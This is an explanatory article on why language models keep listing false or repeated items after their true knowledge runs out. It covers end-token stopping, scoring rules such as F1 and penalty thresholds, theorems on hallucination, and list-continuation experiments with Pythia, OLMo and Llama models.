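# How language models stop, or fail to stop, when they run out of true things to say

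## How a model writes a list and how the list ends

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its response to any input. When a user asks for facts without supplying a document or search tool, the model can draw only on those weights. Researchers call this closed-book recall. It works well for common facts, but a model asked for a list will often give true items first and then continue with false ones in the same format.

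Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, used the prompt "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the numeral 1 on the next line, so that the model has a numbered list to continue. The rings have only five colours: blue, yellow, black, green and red (International Olympic Committee, *Frequently Asked Questions*). A model that has listed all five has twenty lines left and nothing true to put on them. White is the natural sixth answer, and an understandable one, since the committee's *Olympic rings* page refers to "six Olympic colours" by including the background. But no ring is white, and a seventh colour will have even less basis.

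A confabulation is a plausible false statement that a model produces as if it remembered it. Most papers call this a hallucination. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between what it can reliably recall on a subject and what it cannot. An answer reaches exhaustion when the model can reliably recall no more true items. Exhaustion depends on the model as well as on the world. If a model can recall only blue, red and green, its answer reaches exhaustion after those three colours, even though two others would also be correct.

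A list can end too late or too early. Over-listing means adding false or repeated items after the true ones run out. Omission means leaving out a true item, including one the model would recognise if shown it.

### One token at a time

*Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the writing procedure mathematically. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one and appends it, and the computation repeats on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different lists on different runs. The procedure does not require the length of the answer to be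 set at the start.

Ending is one more entry in the vocabulary. The end token (papers write EOS, for "end of sequence") is a special symbol, and when the decoding rule picks it, generation stops. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the exact meaning of its probability. For a text $y$ already written,

$$p(\text{EOS}\mid y)=\frac{P(\text{the whole text is exactly } y)}{P(\text{the text begins with } y)}$$

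The end token's probability after "blue, yellow, black, green and red" is the fraction of the texts a model might produce with that opening that stop there. It can be low for reasons that have little to do with how many colours there are. For example, the IOC's own sentence about the colours continues after "red" with "on a white background".

Base models and chat models differ a good deal in how they stop. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token of web pages, books, code and similar text. Ivgi and colleagues note that developers often pretrain on sequences of a predetermined length, and that the resulting models emit no end token and write until their token budget runs out. In one output they print, a model prompted for 25 planets of the solar system fills its 25 lines, then repeats the prompt and starts over from Mercury. A chat model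 has also been trained on pairs of requests and responses, a step called instruction tuning. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a common format for this training, in which every response closes with the end token, so each one is also an example of stopping.

To measure stopping, researchers must first decide what counts as a stop. The token that ends a response varies by model family. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), a paper on using one model to train another, reports that Kimi-K2.7-Code ends a response with the marker that closes a chat turn, even though its vocabulary also contains a token named EOS. The same paper treats a response that hits the length limit without any end token as truncated. A list cut off this way should be read as truncated too, because the model never ended it. For base models, researchers often accept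 other signs. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of the numbers that models pick when asked for a random one, also counts a line break as a stop, since a one-line answer naturally ends there. Ivgi and colleagues look for a change of topic.

### The probability of a whole list

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, who compare how well models judge single items with how well they list them, write the probability of a complete list as a product. In slightly simpler notation it is

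$$p(e_1,\dots,e_k\mid q)=\underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(e_i\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})}_{\text{which item next}}\;\times\;\underbrace{p(\text{stop}\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_k)}_{\text{stop now}}$$

Here $q$ is the request, $e_1$ is the first item, $e_i$ is the item in position $i$, and $k$ is the number of items in the finished list. The vertical bar means "given". The sign $\prod$ multiplies $k$ terms, one per item. Each term is the probability of writing that item next, given the request and the items already written. The stop term, which is the last factor, is the probability of ending right after item $k$. For the ring colours in the IOC's order, the first two terms are $p(\text{blue}\mid q)$ and $p(\text{yellow}\mid q,\text{blue})$, and the stop term is conditional on all five colours. The formula gives the probability of one order, so the probability of giving exactly those five colours in any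 order is the sum over all 120 orders.

The stop term is easy to overlook, but the calculation is wrong without it. Ansari illustrates this with the answers "1" and "17". A text that begins with "1" may turn out to be "17", so without the stop term the two answers are not mutually exclusive and their probabilities cannot be compared. Likewise, the probability of the five-colour list without its stop term includes the probability of every longer list that starts with the same five colours.

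At each boundary between items, the probabilities of all possible next items and the probability of stopping add up to one. Suppose a numbered list of colours has reached "red", its fifth item. The immediate alternatives are the end token and a line break, which leads to "6." and another colour. The line break carries the combined probability of every possible sixth colour. If that is 0.8, the probability of stopping is 0.2. Greedy decoding will then take the line break and have to name a colour, even if the most likely colour has a probability of only 0.1 and the model barely favours it over the others. With sampling, if the probability of stopping stays at 0.2 from the fifth colour onward, the model adds four more colours on average before the list ends.

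So uncertainty about the next item does not by itself make the list more likely to end. Nothing else in the formula ties stopping to knowledge either. The stop term is conditioned on the request and the items already written, and the formula has no variable for whether those items are true or how many true ones remain. A network computes the stop term from its internal states, so a failed recall might leave a trace there that raises it, but training would have to create that link. The formula is equally compatible with a model that stops after ten items whatever the subject.

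There is good evidence that models learn to stop separately from learning to answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reports the clearest case, which arose from a bug. When a team continued pretraining a base model, its score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems with strict answer formats, fell from 47.27 to 25.14, while its scores on the other fifteen benchmarks rose. The model was reaching correct answers and then continuing to write. On 5,545 problems with a closed set of possible answers, 69.25% of its responses began with the correct one, and 62.66% of those correct openings were followed by extra text, much of it the start of an unrelated web document. The training data contained end tokens, but the code excluded them from the loss, the error measure that training reduces, so the model wasn't trained to predict them.

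The team put that one term back and trained again with everything else unchanged. Correct openings stayed at 69.31%, while surplus text fell to 0.31%. The model that could not stop was evidently just as good at producing the right answers. However, each of these problems has only one answer, so the result concerns stopping after a complete answer, which is easier than noticing that a list has no true items left to add.

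Hewitt and colleagues used three hand-written rules to adjust the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B, a base model from 2023. The first raised the end token's score in step with the response's length, making the model more likely to stop as it went on. The others penalised repeated tokens and shifted the probabilities of 15 particular words. The unmodified base model won 2.4% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of itself, and with all three rules it won 24.4%. Removing the end-token rule cut this to 10.4%, a larger drop than removing either of the others. Because that rule depends only on length, it would push a list of five ring colours and a list of fifty US states towards an ending at the same rate.

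Trained networks can learn something similar on their own. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), networks trained to predict the end token tracked the length of their output in their internal states in a way that otherwise identical networks trained without it did not. Those networks were small by today's standards. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, describes translation systems that gave short outputs too much probability and stopped early, as well as captioning models, tuned on long captions, that kept writing after they had covered everything relevant. The captioning failure closely resembles over-listing, except that a captioning model has the picture to check against, while a model writing a closed-book list has no such check.

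### Scoring a list

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct. Recall, as a score, is the share of all correct items that appear in the list. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of correct items listed, divided by the sum of the number of items listed and the number of correct items that exist.

Suppose a model answers the ring question with blue, yellow, black, green, white and orange. Four of its six items are correct, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The list includes four of the five true colours, so recall is 4/5, or 0.80. F1 is (2 × 4)/(6 + 5), or 0.73. The model has made both errors, omitting red and adding two false colours. Other endings score as follows.

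| List for the ring colours | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four true colours, then an end | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Four true colours, then white and orange | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Five true colours, then white | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Five true colours, then twenty false ones | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

F1 can hide whether a list omits a true item or includes a false one. If there are five correct colours, a list of four of them scores slightly below a list of all five plus an invented sixth. After four correct colours, guessing a fifth raises the expected F1 whenever the guess has more than a 0.44 chance of being right, so a model can gain by writing something that is more likely false than true. Evaluations should therefore report precision and recall separately.

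Repeats also complicate the measurement of precision. In the planets output, Ivgi and colleagues label 8 items correct, 5 false and 12 repeated. Recall is perfect. Precision is 8/13, or 0.62, if only distinct items count, and 8/25, or 0.32, if every line counts. Comparisons between studies can depend on how each one treats repeats.

For prose, researchers first split the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one checkable piece of information. From a model's biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, Ivgi and colleagues get "Elsa Pataky was born in Spain", which is correct, and "Pataky has two older brothers", which they label false. Researchers can then calculate precision as they would for a list. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has the complete set of true statements about a person.

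### Three marks of failure at exhaustion

A model can list false items before it runs out of true ones, because its weights may encode a wrong association that could appear on any line, including the first. Three signs together would show that it had run out.

1. True items come first. The planets output has this form: eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, all of them real bodies that astronomers once classed as planets, then the same names over again. One tidy example proves little, so a proper test compares the order of items in many lists with the order that shuffling would give.

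2. Errors rise after a point, and the point moves with the subject. It should come after about five items for the rings and eight for the planets, or sooner if the model can recall fewer. If errors climb from the tenth line whatever the question, the length of the output is a likelier cause than missing knowledge.

3. The model continues although it was free to stop. A prompt that demands 25 colours fails this condition, because a model that over-lists there is partly doing as it was told. So does a base model that cannot emit an end token. Ivgi and colleagues also tried the prompt without the number, which is fairer. The best case is a chat model with an open request and plenty of room before the length limit.

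A model that ends a list in the right place, after "red", may have stopped only because short lists are common in its training data. Abstention, by contrast, means declining to answer, or ending an answer, because of missing knowledge. Telling the two apart requires a measure of the model's confidence, and that measure is useful only if it has good calibration, meaning that stated or computed confidence matches how often the model is right. For example, about 70 of every 100 items to which a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence are true. Even in a well-calibrated model, low confidence in a sixth colour will not end the list unless something in the model, or in the software around it, connects that confidence to the end token.

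## What theory says about guessing and stopping

Some theorists who study the link between confidence and stopping ask why a model trained on true text produces false statements, and others work out when a scoring rule makes another guess worthwhile. Most of their results concern a single answer to a single question, so applying them to lists requires care.

### Facts that appear only once

The best-known result assumes perfect training data. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that the same model can be used both to predict text and to generate it. Pretraining optimises prediction, and a good predictor should give a fair amount of probability to a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, because people write such sentences all the time. But when the model generates such sentences from scratch, nearly all of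 them will be false.

The setting is deliberately simple. Each training document contains at most one fact, and every fact is true. Unlike the facts of arithmetic, these facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work one out from the others. False statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The model writes without a prompt. It is also calibrated, in the sense that statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

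How often will a new document state a fact that the training data lacked? The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical tool from 1953 that builds on an idea of Alan Turing's, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. To see why it works, take one document out of the pile at random. Its fact is missing from the rest only if no other document states it. (Researchers also use the estimate to gauge how much a model knows but has not listed.)

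Suppose the training data consists of a million posts, and 400,000 of them state a fact that no other post mentions. The estimate is 0.4, so about 40% of new posts will state something absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give about 40% of its probability to statements that it has never seen. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false, and the false ones are far more numerous, so almost all of that 40% goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is

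$$\text{confabulation rate}\;\ge\;\text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of documents. For a million posts the last term is 0.007. If falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one, the term before it is 0.0003, and a perfectly calibrated model confabulates at least 39% of the time.

No one can raise this bound by much. Kalai and Vempala construct a model that, in this example, repeats a training fact 60% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It is very nearly calibrated and confabulates at most 40% of the time. A model can get below the bound by giving up calibration. One that only repeats its training posts makes no errors, but it assigns zero probability to 40% of what people will write next, so it predicts poorly.

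The bound is weakest for the errors users complain about most. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches state a fact found nowhere else. But the title of a published article usually appears many times, on CVs, institutional pages and indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suspect that limited model capacity is the cause. The same goes for many lists. The colours of the Olympic rings must appear in thousands of documents, so facts seen only once cannot explain why a model adds a false sixth colour.

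### Producing an answer and judging one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that receive a prompt and may reply "I don't know". As an opening example, the researchers describe a May 2025 test in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

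Their main step is a reduction, which means a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another. Here the easier problem is judging whether a given response is valid. Take any model that writes responses and turn it into a judge: accept a response if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and reject it otherwise. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible errors. Then test the judge on a mixture in which half the responses are true and half are random errors. Without prompts, the result is

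$$\text{error rate when writing}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate when judging}-\frac{\text{valid responses}}{\text{possible errors}}-\delta$$

With prompts, the fraction becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is about 0.005. If a birthday never appeared in training, a model judging whether a date is correct will be wrong about half the time. Doubling that error rate gives about one, so a calibrated model trained only on examples that state a date would almost always get these birthdays wrong.

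The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at that one threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should be small after pretraining. If the model gave too much or too little probability overall to the responses above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by a constant would reduce the training loss. Training should make such a simple adjustment if the network is flexible.

The inequality implies that a model with poor judgement will make errors in writing, but not that good judgement prevents them. A model could reject "white" whenever someone asks whether it is a ring colour and still write it on the sixth line of a list.

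As a special case, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to confabulate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data. That figure leaves out correction terms, which shrink slowly as the training data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, their theorem guarantees a rate of at least about 19% with a billion training examples, but only about 8% with a million.

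### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

The argument so far concerns pretraining. Developers then train models further, partly to reduce confabulation, but it persists. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how models are tested. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing does better however small $p$ is. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, just as a student gains by answering every question on a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for errors.

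"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded responses as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but the paper suggests that admitting ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing a made-up claim.

Kalai and colleagues themselves call the proof trivial. Their substantial claim is that such benchmarks shape how developers train models. They support it with the survey of grading schemes, but they do not compare models trained under different schemes. Work on rewards for abstention tests the claim more directly.

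It is also unclear how right-or-wrong grading applies to a list. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood. Under that rule, a model does best to stop early. A list of 14 items, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, has only a 49% chance of passing, while a list of one has a 95% chance. But if a grader gives the point only for a complete list, a model never gains by stopping short. The pressure towards over-listing depends on how the developer grades, and scoring each item separately makes that pressure easier to see.

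### When one more item is worth adding

Suppose a grader awards one point for each true item and subtracts $L$ points for each false one. An item with probability $p$ of being true changes the expected score by $p-(1-p)L$. This is positive exactly when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

Ending the list leaves the score unchanged, so a model maximizes its expected score by adding an item if the item's probability is above this threshold and stopping if no remaining candidate's is.

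A hypothetical model has seven candidates for a list, with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. It is well calibrated and writes them in descending order of confidence. The table gives the total expected score for ending the list at each point.

| Last item written | Confidence in it | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
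| 2 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.65 | 2.30 | −0.40 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 3.85 | 1.70 | −2.60 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 3.95 | 0.90 | −5.20 |

With no penalty, the score rises with each item added. It would keep rising past the seventh item as long as the model could find candidates with any chance of being true, so the best policy is never to stop. With $L=1$, the threshold is 0.5 and the best list has four items. Writing all seven earns no more than writing just one. With $L=3$, the threshold is 0.75 and the best list has three items.

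Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for single questions, but they choose the threshold first and derive the penalty from it. An evaluator picks a confidence level $t$, tells the model to answer only above it, and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. (For $t=0.75$ they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) They want the instructions to state the threshold because no single stopping point is right for every penalty. The four-item list above is the best possible under $L=1$ but scores lower than a shorter one under $L=3$. If the penalty is secret, even perfect calibration isn't enough to determine which list would score higher.

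### F1 sets a low bar

Researchers often score lists by F1 instead, and it has a stopping point of its own. Let $T$ be the number of true items listed so far, and let $D$ be the number of items listed plus the number of correct items that exist. Then F1 is $2T/D$. Another item adds one to $D$ and, on average, $p$ to $T$. It improves the expected score when

$$\frac{2(T+p)}{D+1}>\frac{2T}{D},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p>\frac{T}{D}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

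For the list of four ring colours, half of 0.89 gives the 0.44 threshold mentioned earlier.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general result for classifiers, programs that decide which labels apply to an example. If the probabilities are calibrated, the rule that maximises F1 accepts everything with a probability of at least half the best achievable F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) has a shorter derivation. F1 never exceeds 1, so the threshold never exceeds 0.5, and when the best achievable F1 is below 1, maximising it can mean accepting items that are probably false.

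*Optimizing F-measure*, a 2012 paper on the same problem, proves that some cut-off is optimal as long as the scores rank the candidates correctly, even if they aren't calibrated. However, that cut-off is no longer half of F1, so one has to find it from data.

The threshold also depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose an evaluator pools many lists, each with the seven confidences in the table, and computes one F1 score. If the seven candidates include every correct item, the best policy is to list four. That gives an F1 of 0.82 and a threshold of 0.41, just above the fifth item's confidence of 0.4. Now suppose that each subject has five more correct items that the model cannot recall. The best achievable F1 drops to 0.52 and the threshold to 0.26, so the best policy now includes the fifth item, although it is still more likely false than true and the model's confidence in it has not changed.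 F1 therefore favors guessing at lower confidence when the model knows less of a subject, whereas a sensible stopping rule would require higher confidence.

Lipton and colleagues show that if a classifier gives every candidate the same probability, because it has no information that distinguishes them, it maximises expected F1 by accepting them all. They illustrate the danger with biomedical articles that need tags from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. When a classifier has lost the features that predict rare terms, maximising F1 averaged over terms leads it to assign those terms frequently. The equivalent for a closed-book list would be to give the longest list possible when the model knows nothing about the answer.

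### Too little memory to tell true from false

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) finds that limited memory is enough to make a model assert falsehoods, even when it can treat everything it has not memorised as false. That policy seems to offer a way around the bound on facts seen once, since a model following it would miss some truths but assert no falsehoods.

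They treat the model as a membership test. Picture a huge universe of plausible claims in which a small number of facts lie scattered at random. Training stores some information about the facts in the weights. Afterwards the model receives one claim at a time and returns a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the claim is one of those facts. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, deals with how much storage a given level of error requires. Guo and Li's theorem applies it to this test, in the limit where facts are a vanishing share of all claims:

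$$\text{bits needed per fact}=\min\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N)$$

Here $\mu_K$ is the distribution of scores on facts and $\mu_N$ is the distribution of scores on false claims. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far $\mu_K$ departs from $\mu_N$. The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that keep the average errors within chosen limits. Keeping the scores of true claims separate from those of false claims takes memory.

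Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory minimizes log loss, a standard training measure that penalizes confident mistakes severely, by giving every fact the same high score. Most false claims get a score of zero, but a fraction $q$ of them get exactly the same score as the facts. With $b$ bits of memory per fact, $q$ is $2^{-b}$, or 1 in 8 for three bits and 1 in 1,024 for ten. A threshold on the score therefore cannot remove these false claims without removing every fact as well.

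Even a small $q$ can let many false items into a list. If a subject has five true items and a million plausible false ones, a $q$ of 1 in 1,024 leaves nearly a thousand false items with the same score as the five true ones. A model writing a list does not draw its candidates at random, so this arithmetic shows the scale of the problem but does not predict an error rate.

Abstaining more often helps up to a point. For yes-or-no decisions with ten bits of memory per fact, a model that accepts every fact must also accept about 1 in 1,024 false claims. If it rejects a tenth of the facts, the minimum under the theorem falls to about 1 in 3,200. To accept no false claims, a model must either have unlimited memory or reject everything.

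Guo and Li tested the theory on small networks that they trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As the theory predicts, some false strings scored as highly as the true ones. In the setting they measured, the networks used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum to separate the two groups. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained language model, on 10,000 13-digit numbers, random in some runs and real ISBNs in others. In all twelve runs, the model used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the trade-off.

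These experiments support the theorem for facts without a pattern. How much it explains in a large model depends on how much memory the model uses for a given kind of fact, which can't be determined from the model's size. The fine-tuned model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, compared with about 2 in the small networks. Still, unlike the bound on facts seen once, the theorem offers a possible explanation for invented references.

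### Inevitable, or merely improbable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that every computable model must sometimes be wrong, whatever its design or training data. Their proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number the models in a collection 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible inputs the same way. They then define the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. The correct answer to input 0 differs from model 0's output, the correct answer to input 1 differs from model 1's output, and so on.

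A stronger version makes the correct answer to input n differ from the output of every model numbered n or lower. Model 7, for example, is then wrong on input 7 and every later input, so each model in the collection fails on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answers solely to contradict the models, and real facts, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, were not chosen that way. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result but dispute its practical importance. An infinite set of failures can still be very improbable. If the number 1 comes up with probability 1/2, the number 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, then the numbers above 20 form an infinite set with a total probability of about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data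 and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a failure can be made arbitrarily close to zero, even while the number of failing inputs remains infinite.

Their proof also relies on an unrealistic algorithm, a rote memoriser that stores the training answers and returns an empty string for any input it has not seen. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and every training answer must be acceptable. The data required grows exponentially with the length of the input. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4\times10^{28}$ possible inputs of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues use the algorithm only to argue that when a real model confabulates, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the limits of computation. They are persuasive on that narrower point.

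The dispute is partly about definitions. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each input, so an admission of ignorance is usually an error, and so is a list of the five ring colours in any order but one. Suzuki and colleagues allow a set of acceptable outputs, but they count the memoriser's empty string as a failure unless it belongs to that set. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as valid, which removes the impossibility. A program that answers only what it can from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never confabulates. They conclude that confabulation is inevitable only for base models, whose training pushes them towards calibration. Their definition is more useful for the question of when to stop, because ending a list is a form of abstention.

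### How lists differ from single answers

None of the theorems about confabulation compares the tenth item of a list with the first. Kalai and Vempala allow one fact per document, whereas a list contains several, and they warn that their bound may fail if several facts in the same document make confabulation less likely. Guo and Li test claims one at a time. Kalai and colleagues can fit a list into their framework only by giving it a single label, so one false item at the end counts the same as twenty false items. All these results are compatible both with errors spread evenly through a list and with errors that begin only when the true items run out.

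The scoring rules determine how many items to list, but they require a set of candidates with a probability for each. A model that writes one item after another doesn't have this set in advance. Suppose its next three items have confidences of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9, and the penalty is $L=1$. Stopping before the first item below 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.9. Writing all three gives 1.5, because the third item adds more to the expected score than the second subtracts. Leaving out only the second would give 1.7. Stopping at the first weak item is therefore correct only if confidence falls steadily down the list, which has to be tested by experiment.

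The model's confidence in each possible item also changes as the list grows, because each item it adds becomes part of the text it is continuing. Once a list of ring colours includes white, it looks more like a list of colours in general, and orange may become more likely to come next. The worked examples above ignore this effect.

A model's probability of writing an item also differs from the probability that the item is true. At the start of the ring list, any of the five colours could come first, so each might have a probability of 0.2 even though all five are correct. A model that stopped whenever its most probable next item fell below 0.5 would give an empty list. To follow the $L=1$ rule under greedy decoding, a network would have to make the end token more probable than another line exactly when no remaining candidate had better than an even chance of being true. Next-token training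 isn't designed to produce that condition, and a grader who never deducts points for false items gives developers no reason to add it.

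## Experiments that push lists past the last true item

Stopping at the first doubtful item is a good rule only if a model's confidence falls steadily as its list goes on. Ivgi and colleagues tested something close to this in 2024 by making models write past the point where the true items end and labelling every line. Most were base models that few people would choose today. The experiment is still worth examining because the larger benchmarks that followed score whole lists and don't report how accuracy changes from line to line.

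### Twenty-five lines and at most fifteen answers

The researchers collected nearly 300 candidate questions and kept 95, on subjects ranging from geography to sport. Each has a short, complete set of answers, and any graduate student could name some of them. The limit is 15 answers per question in the paper's main text but 10 in its appendix. Every prompt asks for 25 answers, which is at least 10 more than exist, or at least 15 more if the appendix is right.

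An item counts as correct or false the first time it appears in a list, and as a repeat after that. The models came from Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, four families whose weights anyone can download. Pythia is the most useful for comparisons because its eight models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, were all trained on the same data in the same way.

Pythia-12B almost always gave correct items first, then false ones, then repeats. Ivgi and colleagues saw the same order in the other models, with other questions, and with random sampling in place of greedy decoding. To measure it they defined a score, which the paper prints as

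$$\text{ShiftScore}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\mathbb{1}[f_{i+1}\ge f_i]$$

$n$ is the number of items and $f_i$ is the label of item $i$, which is 3 for correct, 2 for false and 1 for a repeat. The term $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of neighbouring pairs that meet the condition.

The inequality in the printed formula seems to be backwards. Labels get lower as a list goes from correct items to false ones to repeats, so the score should count pairs in which the later label is equal or lower. The list of 25 planets, with eight correct items, five false ones and twelve repeats, scores 0.92 under the printed formula, while the same labels in reverse order score a perfect 1. Flipping the inequality swaps the two scores.

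Even the corrected score is a weak test of direction. Randomly ordered planets labels would average 0.67 under either version, so a list in exactly the wrong order would still beat chance easily. Most of the score comes from items of the same kind being grouped together. Part of the order is also fixed by definition, since a repeat can't come before the item it repeats.

Ivgi and colleagues compared the real lists with shuffled ones using a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The p-value was below $10^{-8}$ for every combination of model and question set, so the order is not random. The U statistic counts pairs and can't be negative, so the positive values they report don't show the direction of the order. Better evidence for the direction is their plot of all 95 lists from Pythia-12B, on which they base the "almost always".

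Individual lists can break the pattern. One model, asked to list 25 halogens, began with caesium and neon, which aren't halogens. It then gave fluorine, bromine and iodine, followed by two more non-halogens, sulphur and phosphorus, and then chlorine. Everything after that was false or repeated. Stopping at the first error would have left this list with no correct items, and stopping after iodine would have left out chlorine.

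### Larger models repeat less and invent more

The smallest Pythia models recalled a few items and then repeated them in the surplus lines. Larger models gave more correct items and more false ones, and repeated items less often.

Longer training had much the same effect as greater size. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. With further training, its lists included more correct items and more false ones. Instruction tuning also replaced repeats with false items, and the shift was larger in OLMo and Llama than in Dolly, a more lightly tuned version of Pythia. The exception was Llama 3 70B, whose tuned version listed fewer items of every kind because it often ended the answer or changed the subject early. The share of its items that were false was about the same as in the untuned version.

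The decoding rule also affects which errors appear. Ivgi and colleagues sampled from Pythia-12B at several temperatures; a higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Raising it reduced repeats but produced more false items and fewer correct ones. A correct item with a probability of 0.51 is always chosen under greedy decoding, but sampling misses it almost half the time.

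The researchers rank these fallback behaviours by complexity, from repetition up to confabulation, and say that stronger models fall back on the more complex ones when their knowledge runs out. This change is bad for users because a new and plausible name takes work to check, whereas anyone can see that Vesta appears four times in a list.

They also took 100 list questions from an existing dataset, had ChatGPT replace each subject with a plausible made-up name, and checked by hand that the names were fictitious. For example, a request for 25 manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami, a real artist, became a request for 25 by Haru Tanemura, who is invented. None of the Pythia models declined to answer. The share of items labelled false rose from about 15% in models with under a billion weights to over 30% in larger ones.

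No item about an invented artist can be true, so a small model that names one manga and repeats it 24 times has written 25 false lines, but the labels count only the first as false and the rest as repeats. On a full list of 25, 15% is about four different inventions and 30% is seven or eight. Larger models therefore invented a greater variety of titles, but the experiment doesn't show that small models were any more willing to admit ignorance.

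### Removing the number and asking models to stop

Ivgi and colleagues found the same trend across model sizes when they left out the number and began a prompt with "The following colors are in the Olympic rings". From the small end of the Pythia family to the large end, repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list and false items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

These figures compare small models with large ones under the new prompt, but they don't compare the new prompt with the old one, so they don't show how much the number 25 had contributed. They do show that base models over-list without it. The researchers say the models "volunteer" false items, which is a slightly harsh description of models that emit no end token and can end a list only by changing the subject.

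The researchers next gave base models three worked examples before each question. Each example is introduced as a list of 25 items but ends when the true ones run out: two moons of Mars, six species from *The Lion King*, five vegetables in a Greek salad. A new list then begins immediately. Pythia and OLMo hardly changed, and their lists still averaged over seven false items. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 learned to end lists early, in some cases leaving an average of 20 lines unfilled.

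The model may have detected that it had run out, or it may simply have copied the length of the example lists. A list with 20 lines unfilled has five items, which is close to the lengths in the examples. Pythia-410M apparently copied the length, since it nearly always wrote five items, often including repeats, and then wrote the same list again. Using examples with two items and with twenty would help to separate the two explanations.

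Instruction-tuned models were instead asked directly to complete the list with facts they were sure of and to "stop when you cannot recall additional facts". According to the paper's main text, nearly all of them then produced more false items than they had without the request. The plot captions describe a more mixed result, with some models becoming slightly more likely to stop and others filling in more of the list than before.

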